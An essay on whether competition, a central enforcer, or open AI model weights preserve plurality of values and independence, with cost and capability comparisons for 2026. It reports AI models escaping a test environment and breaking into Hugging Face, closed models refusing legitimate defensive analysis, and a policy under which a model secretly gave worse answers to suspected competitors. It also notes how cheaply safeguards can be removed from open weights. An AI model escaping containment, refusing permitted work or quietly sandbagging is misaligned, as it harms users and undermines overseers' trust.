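A patient group has another option. It can invest everything now, match its rival's growth and spend on its values later. Suppose the group grew this way at 20 percent a year for a hundred years, then spent a tenth of its surplus on its values for one year. It would spend almost as much in that year as it would have over the whole century by setting aside a tenth of its surplus every year.

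Some values can be postponed much more easily than others. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible over the whole future may lose little by waiting. But a community can't keep the Sabbath by planning to keep it in a hundred years, and a rule against lying applies today. If a group invests for a century, its descendants might not want to spend the money as their ancestors intended. AI systems could hold the descendants to the plan, but then they couldn't revise it. So even if patience protects some values from competition, it favors outlooks concerned with distant results over those concerned with how to live now.

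Competitors can also agree to the same limits. In 1833 Britain banned most textile mills from employing children under nine. An owner who disliked hiring eight-year-olds no longer had to fear competition from British mills that hired them. But Parliament had to appoint inspectors to enforce the law, and they had no authority over mills abroad. Rival states might agree not to let their AI agents break certain rules, but they have no government above them to send inspectors.

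### Many communities and one enforcer

The Amish of North America reject many modern machines and end formal schooling at about fourteen. They have grown from a few thousand people in 1900 to about 400,000, because they have large families and most of their children stay. Their growth suggests that competition does not always eliminate values that put their holders at a disadvantage. But they have no army. The United States defends the territory they live in, and its courts protect much of their way of life.

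The philosopher Robert Nozick makes a general case for arrangements of this kind in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argues that no single society could be best for everyone, because people differ so much. He proposes a framework in which people can form communities of any kind, persuade others to join, and leave when they wish. A community may ban private property or require daily prayer, as long as it doesn't force outsiders to do the same. Communities that serve their members badly will tend to lose them, and people can learn from each other's experiments.

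Nozick's framework fails if a community can conquer its neighbors or prevent its members from leaving. He has a central authority protect communities from each other and settle disputes they can't settle peacefully. Plurality of values might then do better under one enforcer than among many independent powers. A community that doesn't have to arm itself or outgrow its rivals can spend part of its surplus on what it cares about.

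AI might allow the enforcer to do less than a human government does. In principle, AI systems could look only for an invasion, a person held against their will or an engineered virus, and report nothing else. It may be easier to build AI that can be trusted with this limited task than AI that can be trusted to govern.

Even so, the enforcer would have to make moral judgments. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice William Douglas objected that the children should have a say, since one of them might want to be a pianist or an astronaut. The right to leave does little for someone who knows nothing of the outside world or lacks the skills to live in it. But an enforcer that requires every community to teach those things is already shaping what their children will value.

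It would also have to decide whom to protect. If it protected only humans, communities could mistreat animals and perhaps digital minds. Protecting animals too would impose a disputed moral view on every community that farms them. People whose faith requires them to convert others by force could not fully practice that faith anywhere.

An enforcer might also abuse its power. Nozick set this problem aside because he had nothing special to add to the existing literature on federations and checks and balances. By Rawls's standard, communities that keep the peace only because they fear the enforcer have a modus vivendi, which could end if someone captured or disabled the enforcer. The communities could set a date on which the enforcer's mandate expires unless most of them renew it, but an enforcer that had stopped obeying them could ignore the date.

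James Madison suggested a different safeguard in *Federalist* No. 46 (1788). He estimated that the new federal government could support an army of at most 25,000 or 30,000, while the states could oppose it with a militia of nearly half a million.

In theory, the same idea works for Nozick's communities. Suppose ten communities each have one unit of military strength and the enforcer has four. If the enforcer turns against them, any five can defeat it together. An alliance that wants to conquer the other communities has to defeat both them and the enforcer, which takes at least eight communities. The enforcer can be stronger than any one community without being stronger than all of them combined. But this requires the communities to stay armed, so many centers of power still protect the plurality of values.

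A balance of power between communities and a central enforcer may not last. American states could no longer resist the federal army, and AI could shift the balance much faster, especially if only the enforcer is allowed to develop the most advanced systems. Communities strong enough to resist the enforcer could also harm each other. This matters most if Bostrom is right that technology may eventually let small groups devastate civilization, because preventing that could require an enforcer that no alliance of communities could defeat.

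### Worlds that pass one test and fail another

In the table, large civil wars also count as failures of peace, because a world with only one center of power would otherwise pass that test automatically.

| World | Many centers of power survive | No large-scale war | Many outlooks last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe in the Thirty Years' War (1618–48) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ten peaceful states that all adopt one creed | Yes | Yes | No |
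| Nozick's communities under an honest enforcer that nobody can resist | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same communities after the enforcer imposes its own creed | No | Yes | No |
| China in the Taiping Rebellion, treated as a world of its own | No | No | Mostly |

The Thirty Years' War killed millions, but most of the major powers survived it, much as they do in the durable but warlike systems Waltz described. The peace of 1648 recognized Catholics, Lutherans and Calvinists within the Holy Roman Empire. China's government destroyed the Taiping movement and its unusual form of Christianity, while the country's older traditions survived.

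These cases show that no kind of stability guarantees another, but two kinds could still tend to rise and fall together. To find out, researchers would have to measure each kind separately across many regions and periods, for example by recording how often states lose their independence, how many people die in wars, and the effective number of outlooks that people can live by. If persistence and peace are linked, regions that become more peaceful should also lose fewer states. The world since 1945 fits that pattern, but nuclear weapons could have caused both changes. The evidence would be stronger if the pattern also held among states with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally.

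To test whether persistence and values are linked, researchers could look for cases where the number of centers of power changes for reasons unrelated to people's values. Suppose three of a country's five independent AI suppliers go bankrupt. If people's opinions there then become more alike than in similar countries that still have five suppliers, having many suppliers probably helps preserve variety. If opinions converge fastest where suppliers compete hardest, that would support Alexander and Hendrycks.

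Researchers could also let populations of AI agents compete under different rules, and see whether those that spend part of their surplus on values die out and whether an enforcer prevents this. The experiment could simulate thousands of generations quickly, but its result would depend heavily on the growth rate the researchers chose, as it does in the case of the two groups that each start with half the world.

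## Whether open weights make their holders independent

A world has many independent centers of power only if many actors can keep using AI when a stronger actor wants them to stop. Few states and hardly any communities could train a leading model, but any of them with a fast connection can download one in an afternoon. Publishing models certainly spreads a capability, but holders may still depend on others for much of what makes it useful, so it may spread less power than advocates of open weights often conclude.

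### What a holder gains

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly people who rent AI can lose it. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment article (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026), recounts how Anthropic had extended access to Mythos, then its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, Washington directed the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. It also barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public. Both restrictions were later lifted, but in the meantime a foreign hospital that had built its records system on Fable would have had to manage without it, while one running downloaded weights on its own computers could have carried on as before.

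Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists several benefits of open weights in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Holders keep access to a model even if its developer withdraws it. They can run it privately, so no data goes back to the developer, and they can adapt it to their own tasks. They pay only for computing.

Holders of open weights also don't depend on the developer's judgment about what they should be doing. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. According to Hrant Kostanyan's article for the World Economic Forum, Hugging Face's staff tried to analyze the attack with leading closed models, which refused because the work looked like hacking, so the staff turned to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Kostanyan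 has an interest in promoting open weights, but the example is a good one because the defenders had no time to negotiate an exemption.

The developer still decides which skills the released weights include. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, cut hacking data before it released the model's weights. A holder who wants the model for defense may therefore have to restore a skill that the developer removed. The license can also restrict holders. Kimi K3's license has special terms for businesses with revenue above certain limits, so a large company may need Moonshot's permission, though a foreign government could probably ignore the license at home.

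### Having a capability and being a center of power

A center of power must be able to act without permission. Open weights help their holders do that, but they do little to help them survive hostility from others. If soldiers seize a town's servers, copies of the model will still exist elsewhere, but the town won't be able to use them.

A public release also gives the same file to everyone, including the holder's rivals. Suppose two neighboring states download the same model, and one has 500 servers to run it on while the other has 5,000. Both gain a capability, but the state with more servers can put ten times as many AI agents to work on weapons, intelligence or trade. If the two were evenly matched before AI mattered, the release may have made the state with fewer servers less secure.

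Whether open weights let a holder replace its suppliers is harder to judge. A holder can keep using the model it has without the developer, but it may still need the developer for the next model, a chipmaker for hardware, and engineers who know how to adapt the model. How much each need matters depends largely on how good open models are and what they cost to run.

### The gap between open and closed models

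The four-month lag that Epoch AI found on its general index is at the low end of recent estimates. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, note that the gap was slightly smaller in October 2025, at three months. Other tests give larger figures:

| Tester and date | What it tested | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4, overall | about 8 months |
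| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The first row is a result from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The figures in the last two rows come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025, so open models have been catching up on its tests. But it warns that they may not match the large jumps closed models made in April 2026. The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest closed models.

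A lag in months doesn't tell a holder which tasks it will be unable to do. Amazon's comparison of its own open model, Ergo, with other models is more useful for that. Amazon (2026) released Ergo on December 1 and reported the percentage of tasks that each model solved on its first attempt:

| Model | Public coding test (DeepSWE) | Amazon's private coding test | Amazon's private test of very long tasks |
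|---|---|---|---|
| Ergo (open) | 74.2 | 65.4 | 20.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | 77.9 | 58.6 | 13.1 |
| Mistral Large 4 (open) | 59.1 | 39.4 | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 71.3 | 85.3 | 60.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | 75.2 | 78.7 | 72.6 |

The open model Kimi K3.1 Pro comes first on the public test, but closed models lead on the other tasks. Opus 5.5 solves 85 percent of the tasks that Amazon drew from its own businesses and kept out of Ergo's training, while Ergo solves 65 percent. On very long tasks, Fable 5.2 solves three and a half times as many as the best open model. Amazon may have built Ergo for work like its own, which would raise Ergo's score, but it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the lead of its closed competitors. These results also fit the view in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than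 open models with similar scores.

Some of the private results are encouraging for holders of open weights. Ergo beats GPT-5.5, a closed model from April 2026, on both of Amazon's tests. Mistral Large 4, a European model, does about as well on the coding test as Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model of the previous generation. An organization that was satisfied with last spring's best closed models could now own a model that is comparable for many purposes.

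These comparisons leave out unreleased closed models, so Epoch AI infers that the true lag may exceed four months, according to Tech Jack Solutions. If a laboratory uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, an open model that is four months behind the best released models is seven months behind the laboratory's newest one.

How much it matters that others have better models depends on what the holder wants to do. A school's AI tutor doesn't get worse when someone elsewhere builds a better one, but a bank defending itself against hackers becomes more vulnerable, because its attackers may be using the better model.

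### Running Kimi K3 for a household, a town and a state

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and K3.1 Pro is the same size. K3 uses only about 104 billion of them for each token, the piece of a word that a model reads or writes at one time. This saves computation but not memory, because the model may use any of the others for the next token. The chipmaker AMD (2026) lists the file at 1.56 terabytes and describes a working setup with eight of its most advanced chips. *What Kimi K3 Costs to Run* (Dugan, 2026) puts the rent for a server with eight similar chips at about $38 an hour, or $27,800 a month, whether or not anyone uses it.

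The 20,000 people in the valley with its own language could share one server. By Dugan's figures, the server can hold about 400 moderately long requests at once, enough for one resident in fifty to use it at the same time, though answers might be slow. The table applies the same ratio to a state of ten million people and compares both with a household of four.

| Holder | Servers | Rent per month | Rent per person per month |
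|---|---|---|---|
| Household of four | 1 | $27,800 | $6,950 |
| Town of 20,000 | 1 | $27,800 | $1.39 |
| State of 10 million | 500 | $13.9 million | $1.39 |

For a household, this makes no sense. Dugan estimates that even a heavy user would pay at most about $750 a month to use the model over the internet. Compressing the model doesn't make it small enough for a consumer graphics card. According to Featherless, a company that rents out access to models, the smallest published version takes up 466 gigabytes, while the largest such card holds 32. Someone could run the model from a computer's ordinary memory instead, but it would write at most 11 tokens a second, or about 29 million in a month of running day and night. Dugan's heavy user consumes almost twice that.

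Households can run smaller models themselves. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year of their release. If that still holds, a family can own AI that is about a year behind the frontier, which is enough for private advice or schoolwork but not for resisting a government that has the newest models.

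The town can easily afford its one server at $1.39 per resident a month, but one server is the bare minimum. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for serious use, according to Northflank, another hosting company. That would take eight servers and cost about $11 per resident a month. The town also has to find engineers. Dugan notes that Kimi K3 needs specially adapted software, and someone must repair it when it fails. Adapting the model to the valley's language takes more memory and skill than running it. The town might share engineers with neighboring towns, but it would then depend on those towns.

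The town also depends on whoever owns the server it rents. The suitable chips that Dugan's company offers are in Atlanta, Richmond and Kansas City, where American law applies. The town can move its copy of the model to another provider, which it couldn't do with a closed model, but only if another provider agrees to host it. In November 2026, TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) appeared beside a headline reporting that Oracle had reportedly canceled a $7 billion lease of AI chips to the Chinese company Tencent under American pressure.

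Buying the hardware avoids this danger. Featherless prices two servers with slightly older chips, enough to run one nearly uncompressed copy of the model, at about $740,000. That is $37 for each resident of the town, not counting electricity, cooling and staff. The state would pay $370 million for 500 such pairs.

The state's rent of $167 million a year is about 0.3 percent of the $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to spend on computing in 2026. Many governments can afford to run a leading open model for their whole population, but very few could afford to develop the next one.

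### Who has the chips

China is the best test of whether a country can use open models without American suppliers, because it publishes most of the leading ones and also makes its own AI chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to study a site in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, China's largest AI chip developer. Based on the number and size of the cooling units, it estimates that four buildings could supply their computers with 286 megawatts. It then uses Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips probably fill the three buildings already in operation. It estimates that those three have the computing capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, or 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

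Their estimate is rough, ranging from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2. Even at the upper figure, Horinger, which is probably one of China's largest AI sites, has far less compute than Colossus 2, and they expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

For running models, however, Horinger is very large. A server with eight of Nvidia's newer chips is equivalent to about 20 H100s, so the state of ten million people needs the equivalent of 10,000 H100s. At that rate, Horinger could serve about 80 million people at the same modest level, if Huawei's chips ran the model as efficiently. China's chip shortage therefore slows its companies' training of new models more than it limits people's use of existing ones.

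Chinese developers are moving toward domestic hardware. Huawei has announced that its chips can run Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to TechNode. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle a substantial part of the live traffic for one of its models. It reportedly plans to train its next major model, V5, on Huawei chips as well. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) describes a reported plan to install 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia. If V5 turns out well, DeepSeek will have shown that it can run a leading model and train its replacement without Nvidia.

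A government outside China that loses access to American chips may be unable to buy Huawei's instead. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce roughly 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei has postponed selling its AI chips worldwide. The government could keep using the chips it owns, but if a tenth of those still working failed each year, it would have 59 percent left after five years.

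### Four scenarios for middle powers

Winter-Levy and his colleagues at Carnegie argue that a middle power's best strategy depends on how fast the frontier advances and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives such as open models. Combining these two factors gives four scenarios, called Adopt for Advantage, Transform or Die, Tiered Access and Chokepoint World.

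Chokepoint World combines fast progress with a large premium. One company or a small group builds systems that others can't copy, partly because leading laboratories have learned to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. America keeps its lead in chips, and its security agencies restrict the best models much more tightly than they did in June. Open weights are still available, but they are so far behind that owning them gives a country little bargaining power. The article suggests that some middle powers should instead secure a place in the supply chain that the United States can't do without.

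Judging by the names of the other scenarios, Tiered Access seems to describe a large premium with slower progress, Transform or Die a small premium with fast progress, and Adopt for Advantage a small premium with slow progress. Weights are worth most when progress is slow and the premium is small, because a downloaded model then stays close to the best for years. If progress is fast but the premium stays small, holders can keep up only by replacing their models every few months. They are safe from losing the models they have, but they depend on a steady supply of new releases.

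Amazon's results make it hard to assign late 2026 to a single scenario, because the premium is small for routine coding and large for very long tasks. If the most valuable work shifts toward long tasks, as seems likely once AI agents can manage whole projects, holders of open weights could end up in Chokepoint World even if the lag in months never grows.

The Carnegie paper acknowledges that speed and the premium are linked, since heavy spending on computing may increase both. It recommends finding leverage at chokepoints because this helps in almost every scenario. Governments have also tried building national models, pooling resources, promoting adoption and betting on new kinds of AI. Open weights could support several of these efforts, especially adoption, at far lower cost than a national model. But they don't provide leverage, because no country can threaten to withhold a file that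 everyone has.

### Relying on a few publishers

A million different downloads may come from a handful of developers. Alibaba said in September 2025 that people had built more than 170,000 models on its Qwen family. The count is the company's own and includes many small experiments, but it shows roughly how many models can share one ancestor. If 500 of 1,000 adapted models come from one family, 300 from another and 200 from a third, the effective number of families is 2.6.

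Models in one family can share weaknesses that none of their owners introduced. Kostanyan compares reliance on a few closed laboratories to planting one variety of corn, which a single blight can destroy. The comparison also applies to open families, where repairs may be slower because nobody can push an update to every copy. Models can also inherit values. A model whose developer trained it to avoid certain political subjects may keep avoiding them after a school has adapted it to teach chemistry, and the school may never notice. Inherited values would add to the similarity that researchers already find between models from different companies.

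Holders can remove some of the flaws they inherit from a model's developer. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors, then published the result. Perplexity succeeded because it had capable engineers and knew what to look for, and a flaw that nobody knows about is much harder to remove.

Holders of open weights also cannot count on receiving the next model. *Open or closed AI?* (Jaipragas 2026), a column in Singapore's *Straits Times*, argues that both the United States and China have recently indicated that they would shut the rest of the world out of their best models. The United States has briefly done so. The evidence that China would is weaker, and its official position is the opposite. *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen 2026) reports that in July President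 Xi Jinping pledged China's commitment to open-source models and to providing AI as an "international public good". It adds that the winner of this contest will gain leverage over countries that come to depend on its technology. A pledge to release future models is much easier to withdraw than weights that have already been published.

The supply of new open weights can shrink without government involvement. Epoch AI's data show that Alibaba published weights for one Qwen3 model in 2025 but offered its larger Qwen3-Max only as a service. Interconnects expects Chinese open-weight laboratories to run into funding trouble before others do, and their models to show the effects three to nine months later. Open developers may also depend on closed ones, whose models' outputs they can use to train their own, a practice called distillation. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi considers Kimi K3 "somewhat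 distilled", so if American developers protected their models better against distillation, China's release of good open models could slow.

If five publishers each had an independent 20 percent chance of stopping publishing within two years, the chance of all five stopping would be about 0.03 percent. But if all the leading publishers were Chinese and Beijing had a 10 percent chance of ordering them to stop, that chance would be at least 10 percent. Ergo, a comparable American model, therefore makes holders more independent even if they never download it.

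Suppose all open-weight releases ended today, leaving holders with models four months behind the frontier that could handle tasks half as long. If the task length frontier models can handle kept doubling every four months and holders made no progress of their own, their models would handle tasks a sixteenth as long as the frontier's after a year and 1/128 as long after two. If it doubled only once a year, holders' models would handle tasks an eighth as long after two years.

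Holders would probably make some progress. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more training added. In about three months, Moonshot raised the model's score on an internal test of long coding tasks from 56 to 61 percent. Others could in principle do the same with the published weights. But Moonshot used substantially more computing power for this than for the equivalent stage of K3's training, and its staff had built K3.

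### What would settle the matter

The best evidence would come from holders who lost a supplier. Researchers could compare foreign organizations that relied on Fable in June 2026 with similar ones that ran open models, and count how many services each group had to suspend. Because the US government soon restored access, the comparison would show whether open weights keep services running, but not whether holders can improve their models on their own.

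China's experience under American chip restrictions has lasted much longer. Its developers have kept releasing models that trail the frontier by months rather than years, which suggests that a large state can lose an important supplier and still make progress. However, Chinese companies have had smuggled chips, some access to American models, and a domestic chip industry, so their success is weak evidence of how a country like Portugal or Kenya would fare.

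A government could find out more by disconnecting its hospitals, tax offices and schools from all foreign AI services and cloud providers for a month and recording what stopped working. In a longer trial, it could give a team the weights of one model, a fixed stock of chips and no outside help for eighteen months. Independent testers would then compare the team's model with the newest closed ones on private tasks that the team couldn't have trained for.

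If services kept running and the team's model stayed within a year of the frontier, open weights would have brought the country close to technological independence. If services kept running but the model fell steadily further behind, the country would have a dependable tool but would still need foreign developers to remain competitive. If hospitals failed in the first week because only a foreign contractor's staff understood the system, the government would know to train its own engineers before buying more chips.

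## What each meaning of stability implies for releasing model weights

Suppose a developer in one of the ten states has built a model about four months behind the best closed models and must decide whether to publish its weights. The best model already available to download is eight months behind. If the length of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four months, the new model can handle tasks half as long as the best closed models can, and the downloadable one a quarter as long.

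The developer should judge the release by the difference it makes. Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Open vs. Closed*, describe this as weighing marginal risks and marginal benefits. The difference also depends on other developers. If one of them will publish an equally good model in three months, withholding this one only delays the benefits and harms.

The table gives a verdict on publishing for each meaning of stability and each kind of actor.

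| Whose power counts | Persistence | Peace | Plurality of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | For, if they have chips | Depends on which state catches up | Slightly for |
| Firms | For firms that use AI, perhaps against rival developers | Little effect | For, if many firms adapt the model |
| Communities | Slightly for | Against, if a small group could kill millions | For, if enough of them adapt the model |
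| Individuals | Slightly for | Against, if one person could kill millions | Slightly for, since most will keep the defaults |

Some meanings of stability provide only weak reasons for or against the release because it would change little. It would hardly affect peace among firms, and few individuals could run so large a model at home, though they would be able to choose among companies that host it.

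### Three states and one release

Suppose the leading state runs the best closed model on 1,000 servers, a second state runs the best open model on 500, and a third runs the same open model on five. A crude measure of each state's AI power is its number of servers multiplied by the length of the tasks its model can handle, with the best closed model's task length set at 1.

The release raises the second state's power from 125 to 250 and the third's from 1.25 to 2.5, while the leader stays at 1,000. The effective number of AI powers rises from 1.25 to 1.48, and it would rise almost as much if the third state gained nothing from the release. Someone who wants many states to stay independent should therefore favor the release, mainly because it helps the second state keep up. The third state can run better hospitals and tax offices, but it is hardly more able to resist the other two.

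The effect on peace differs between pairs of states. Suppose each state also has conventional forces worth 100 on the same scale. The release cuts the leader's advantage over the second state from 4.9:1 to 3.1:1, so the second state has less reason to attack before it falls further behind. But the second state's advantage over the third grows from 2.2:1 to 3.4:1 as soon as the second state installs the model. If those two are hostile neighbors, this sudden shift may create a commitment problem.

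Rivals can also test the released model to find out what the publisher was able to build some months ago, which may alarm a government that thought it was ahead. To feel safe, they would need to know whether the publisher is holding back a much stronger model, and they can't learn that from the released one.

### Konwinski's case against a permissioned frontier

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski is more concerned about firms. He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. But he thinks a handful of companies are starting to decide, in the name of safety, who may work on the most advanced AI and what research they may do. He calls this a "permissioned frontier".

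Konwinski's example is an Anthropic policy that allowed its AI to give worse answers, without saying so, to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticized it. Konwinski objects less to the policy than to Anthropic's assumption that the decision was its to make. He co-founded Perplexity, which retrained DeepSeek's R1, so he has a commercial interest in open models, but his point about who decides doesn't depend on that.

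He also argues that concentration makes AI less safe. Medicine and aviation improved because many people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes, and he wants more of the best researchers to be able to do the same for AI without joining a secretive laboratory. The comparison with aviation is limited, because regulators can ground every aircraft of the same type after a crash, but nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

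Konwinski defends persistence, and by actors he means firms and the researchers who depend on them. His argument doesn't settle whether to publish the weights. Researchers who download a model can study it, but they can't build the next one without far more computing power. He therefore rejects "openness at all costs" and proposes a research commons, funded by governments, donors and companies, with enough computing power to work at the frontier. The commons could give researchers access to a dangerous model without publishing its weights.

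The commons would be a center of power only if its funders couldn't easily shut it down. Konwinski concedes that its budget would not match those of the largest laboratories, but hopes that having less money would lead it to ideas they overlook. He is encouraged by the internet, which its designers kept open even though telephone and computing companies had strong incentives to close it. But training a leading model costs billions of dollars, whereas adopting an internet protocol costs very little, so the commons would have to keep persuading its funders to pay.

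### What free models do to paid ones

Firms that use AI clearly gain from the release. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that 24 other organizations signed, argues that open models keep customers from getting locked into one provider and create competition among developers, cloud companies and chipmakers. Nvidia would profit from this because it sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, but open models do lower prices. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for routine tasks.

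When a developer releases model weights, its rivals may lose the revenue that pays for their next models. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, calls open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" for this reason. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, replies that customers will keep paying for the best models if those are much more valuable than free ones, and that if customers switch, the difference wasn't worth the price. Stout adds that Linux, a free operating system, did not stop companies from investing in software, and that they made money from what they built on top of it.

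However, the best models could be valuable and investment could still be lost. A developer may build something very valuable but have only a few months to profit from it. In the example, the release cuts the time before customers can get an equally good model for free from eight months to four. This matters less if the developer replaces its own model every few months anyway.

An investor told Axios that open models will eventually handle 95 percent of companies' queries. Closed developers could lose a smaller share of their revenue, because the remaining queries are the hardest. If each of those brings in 50 times as much as a routine one, closed developers keep 72 percent of their revenue. In the earlier example of a $200 billion market where staying at the frontier costs each company $40 billion a year, a 28 percent loss would reduce the number of companies the market can support from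 five to three.

Whether a release makes the market more stable therefore depends on which firms one counts. After the release, hundreds of companies could offer a good model without anyone's permission, but fewer might be able to build a better one. Someone worried about high prices should welcome the additional sellers, but anyone who fears that a single company will outgrow all the others should ask how much revenue the release would take from that company's closest rivals.

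### Judging a release by its worst user

For ordinary crime, people can add up the gains and losses from a release. If it leads to $2 billion in theft but helps defenders prevent $3 billion, it does more good than harm. That reasoning fails if a single user could kill millions of people, and nobody can take the model back from that user.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, argues that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the open model GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks SaferAI gave it, which covered hacking and biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking test. Training an open model to refuse would not help for long, because users can remove the safeguards. The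 House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost of doing this to a newer model from GLM-5.2's developer at a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. People can get around closed models' safeguards too, but the developer can then repair them.

Papadatos thinks attackers also adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects the imbalance to be worst in biology. In a July 2026 post, he worries that capable models may help people quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while a defense would take years even in the best case. He wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo mandatory safety testing before release, but he doesn't want to ban open models.

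Scott Alexander is willing to wait before banning dangerous open models. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, which he wrote for Astral Codex Ten in August, he argues that AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. The first small attack would then frighten governments into a ban before anyone could carry out a large one. He also notes that most bioterrorists are ineffective. The median number of deaths in Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups is zero.

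This plan depends on a small attack coming soon enough to serve as a warning. Going from twice to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings, or three years at one every four months. If serious attempts happen at random about once every five years, there is a 55 percent chance that none will happen in that time. Alexander acknowledges the danger but expects AI to make attempts more frequent too. A ban also wouldn't remove the models people already had, so the warning would come too late if one of those could help with a much larger attack.

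Hacking has been an early test of such fears. In April 2026, Anthropic judged its model Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. By September, the newest open model from China's Z.ai could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos, according to an American developer whose findings the House Homeland Security Committee reports. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls that more than a month after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, he wrote that little seemed to have changed and concluded that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April.

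"Black October" then brought a rush of newly disclosed flaws in widely used software. Lambert, who favors open models, largely stands by what he wrote but admits he is nervous. He points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who visited it in the Firefox browser, but a criminal would still have had to get people to visit. But the House committee says that someone did break into several of South Korea's largest banks within days, reportedly using a Chinese hacking tool and a DeepSeek model.

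So far the evidence supports Lambert on hacking, since the harm has grown but has not become catastrophic. It is much weaker evidence about biology, where defenses take far longer to put in place.

### Adapting a model or inheriting its defaults

The release helps plurality of values if enough communities adapt the model. Suppose 100 communities use assistants from four closed developers, 25 communities each, so the effective number of assistants is 4. After the release, 60 communities switch to the free model and the four closed developers keep ten each. If nobody changes the free model, the effective number falls to 2.5. If 30 of the 60 each retrain it thoroughly enough to reflect their own outlook, the number rises to 7.5. The release increases variety as long as at least 15 of the 60 do this.

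People need more than downloaded weights to retrain a model. Bateman and colleagues point out that an open model may be poorly documented and work badly in languages other than English, while a nonprofit could offer a closed model with free support for people in poor countries. People in the valley with its own language might get more from the nonprofit, though they would then need its permission.

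A community may not know whose defaults it has inherited. The House committee notes that companies can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Developers could make adaptation easier by also publishing the base model, the version they haven't yet trained in how to behave, which carries fewer of their choices. But that version also hasn't been trained to refuse dangerous requests, so publishing it would help plurality and weaken safety from misuse.

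### The dispute over Chinese open models

These concerns came into conflict in July 2026, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training the model on outputs from Anthropic's Fable, and the Treasury secretary raised the possibility of sanctions. Nvidia and its allies published their letter two days later. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Google and OpenAI soon signed it too. Anthropic did not, and the White House adviser David Sacks accused it of using safety to protect its business.

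Much of the argument was between people answering different questions. The letter is mainly about whether firms can choose and control the AI they use. The House committee is concerned with one country's independence. It compares Chinese models to Huawei's telephone equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and Congress later spent $5 billion to remove.

Amodei most fears that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than America's and gain permanent military superiority. He considers open weights irrelevant to this danger, because the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. He would instead restrict chip sales and large-scale distillation. Open weights do matter to his second fear, misuse by individuals, but he thinks banning American companies from using them wouldn't help, because criminals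 and terrorists would ignore the ban.

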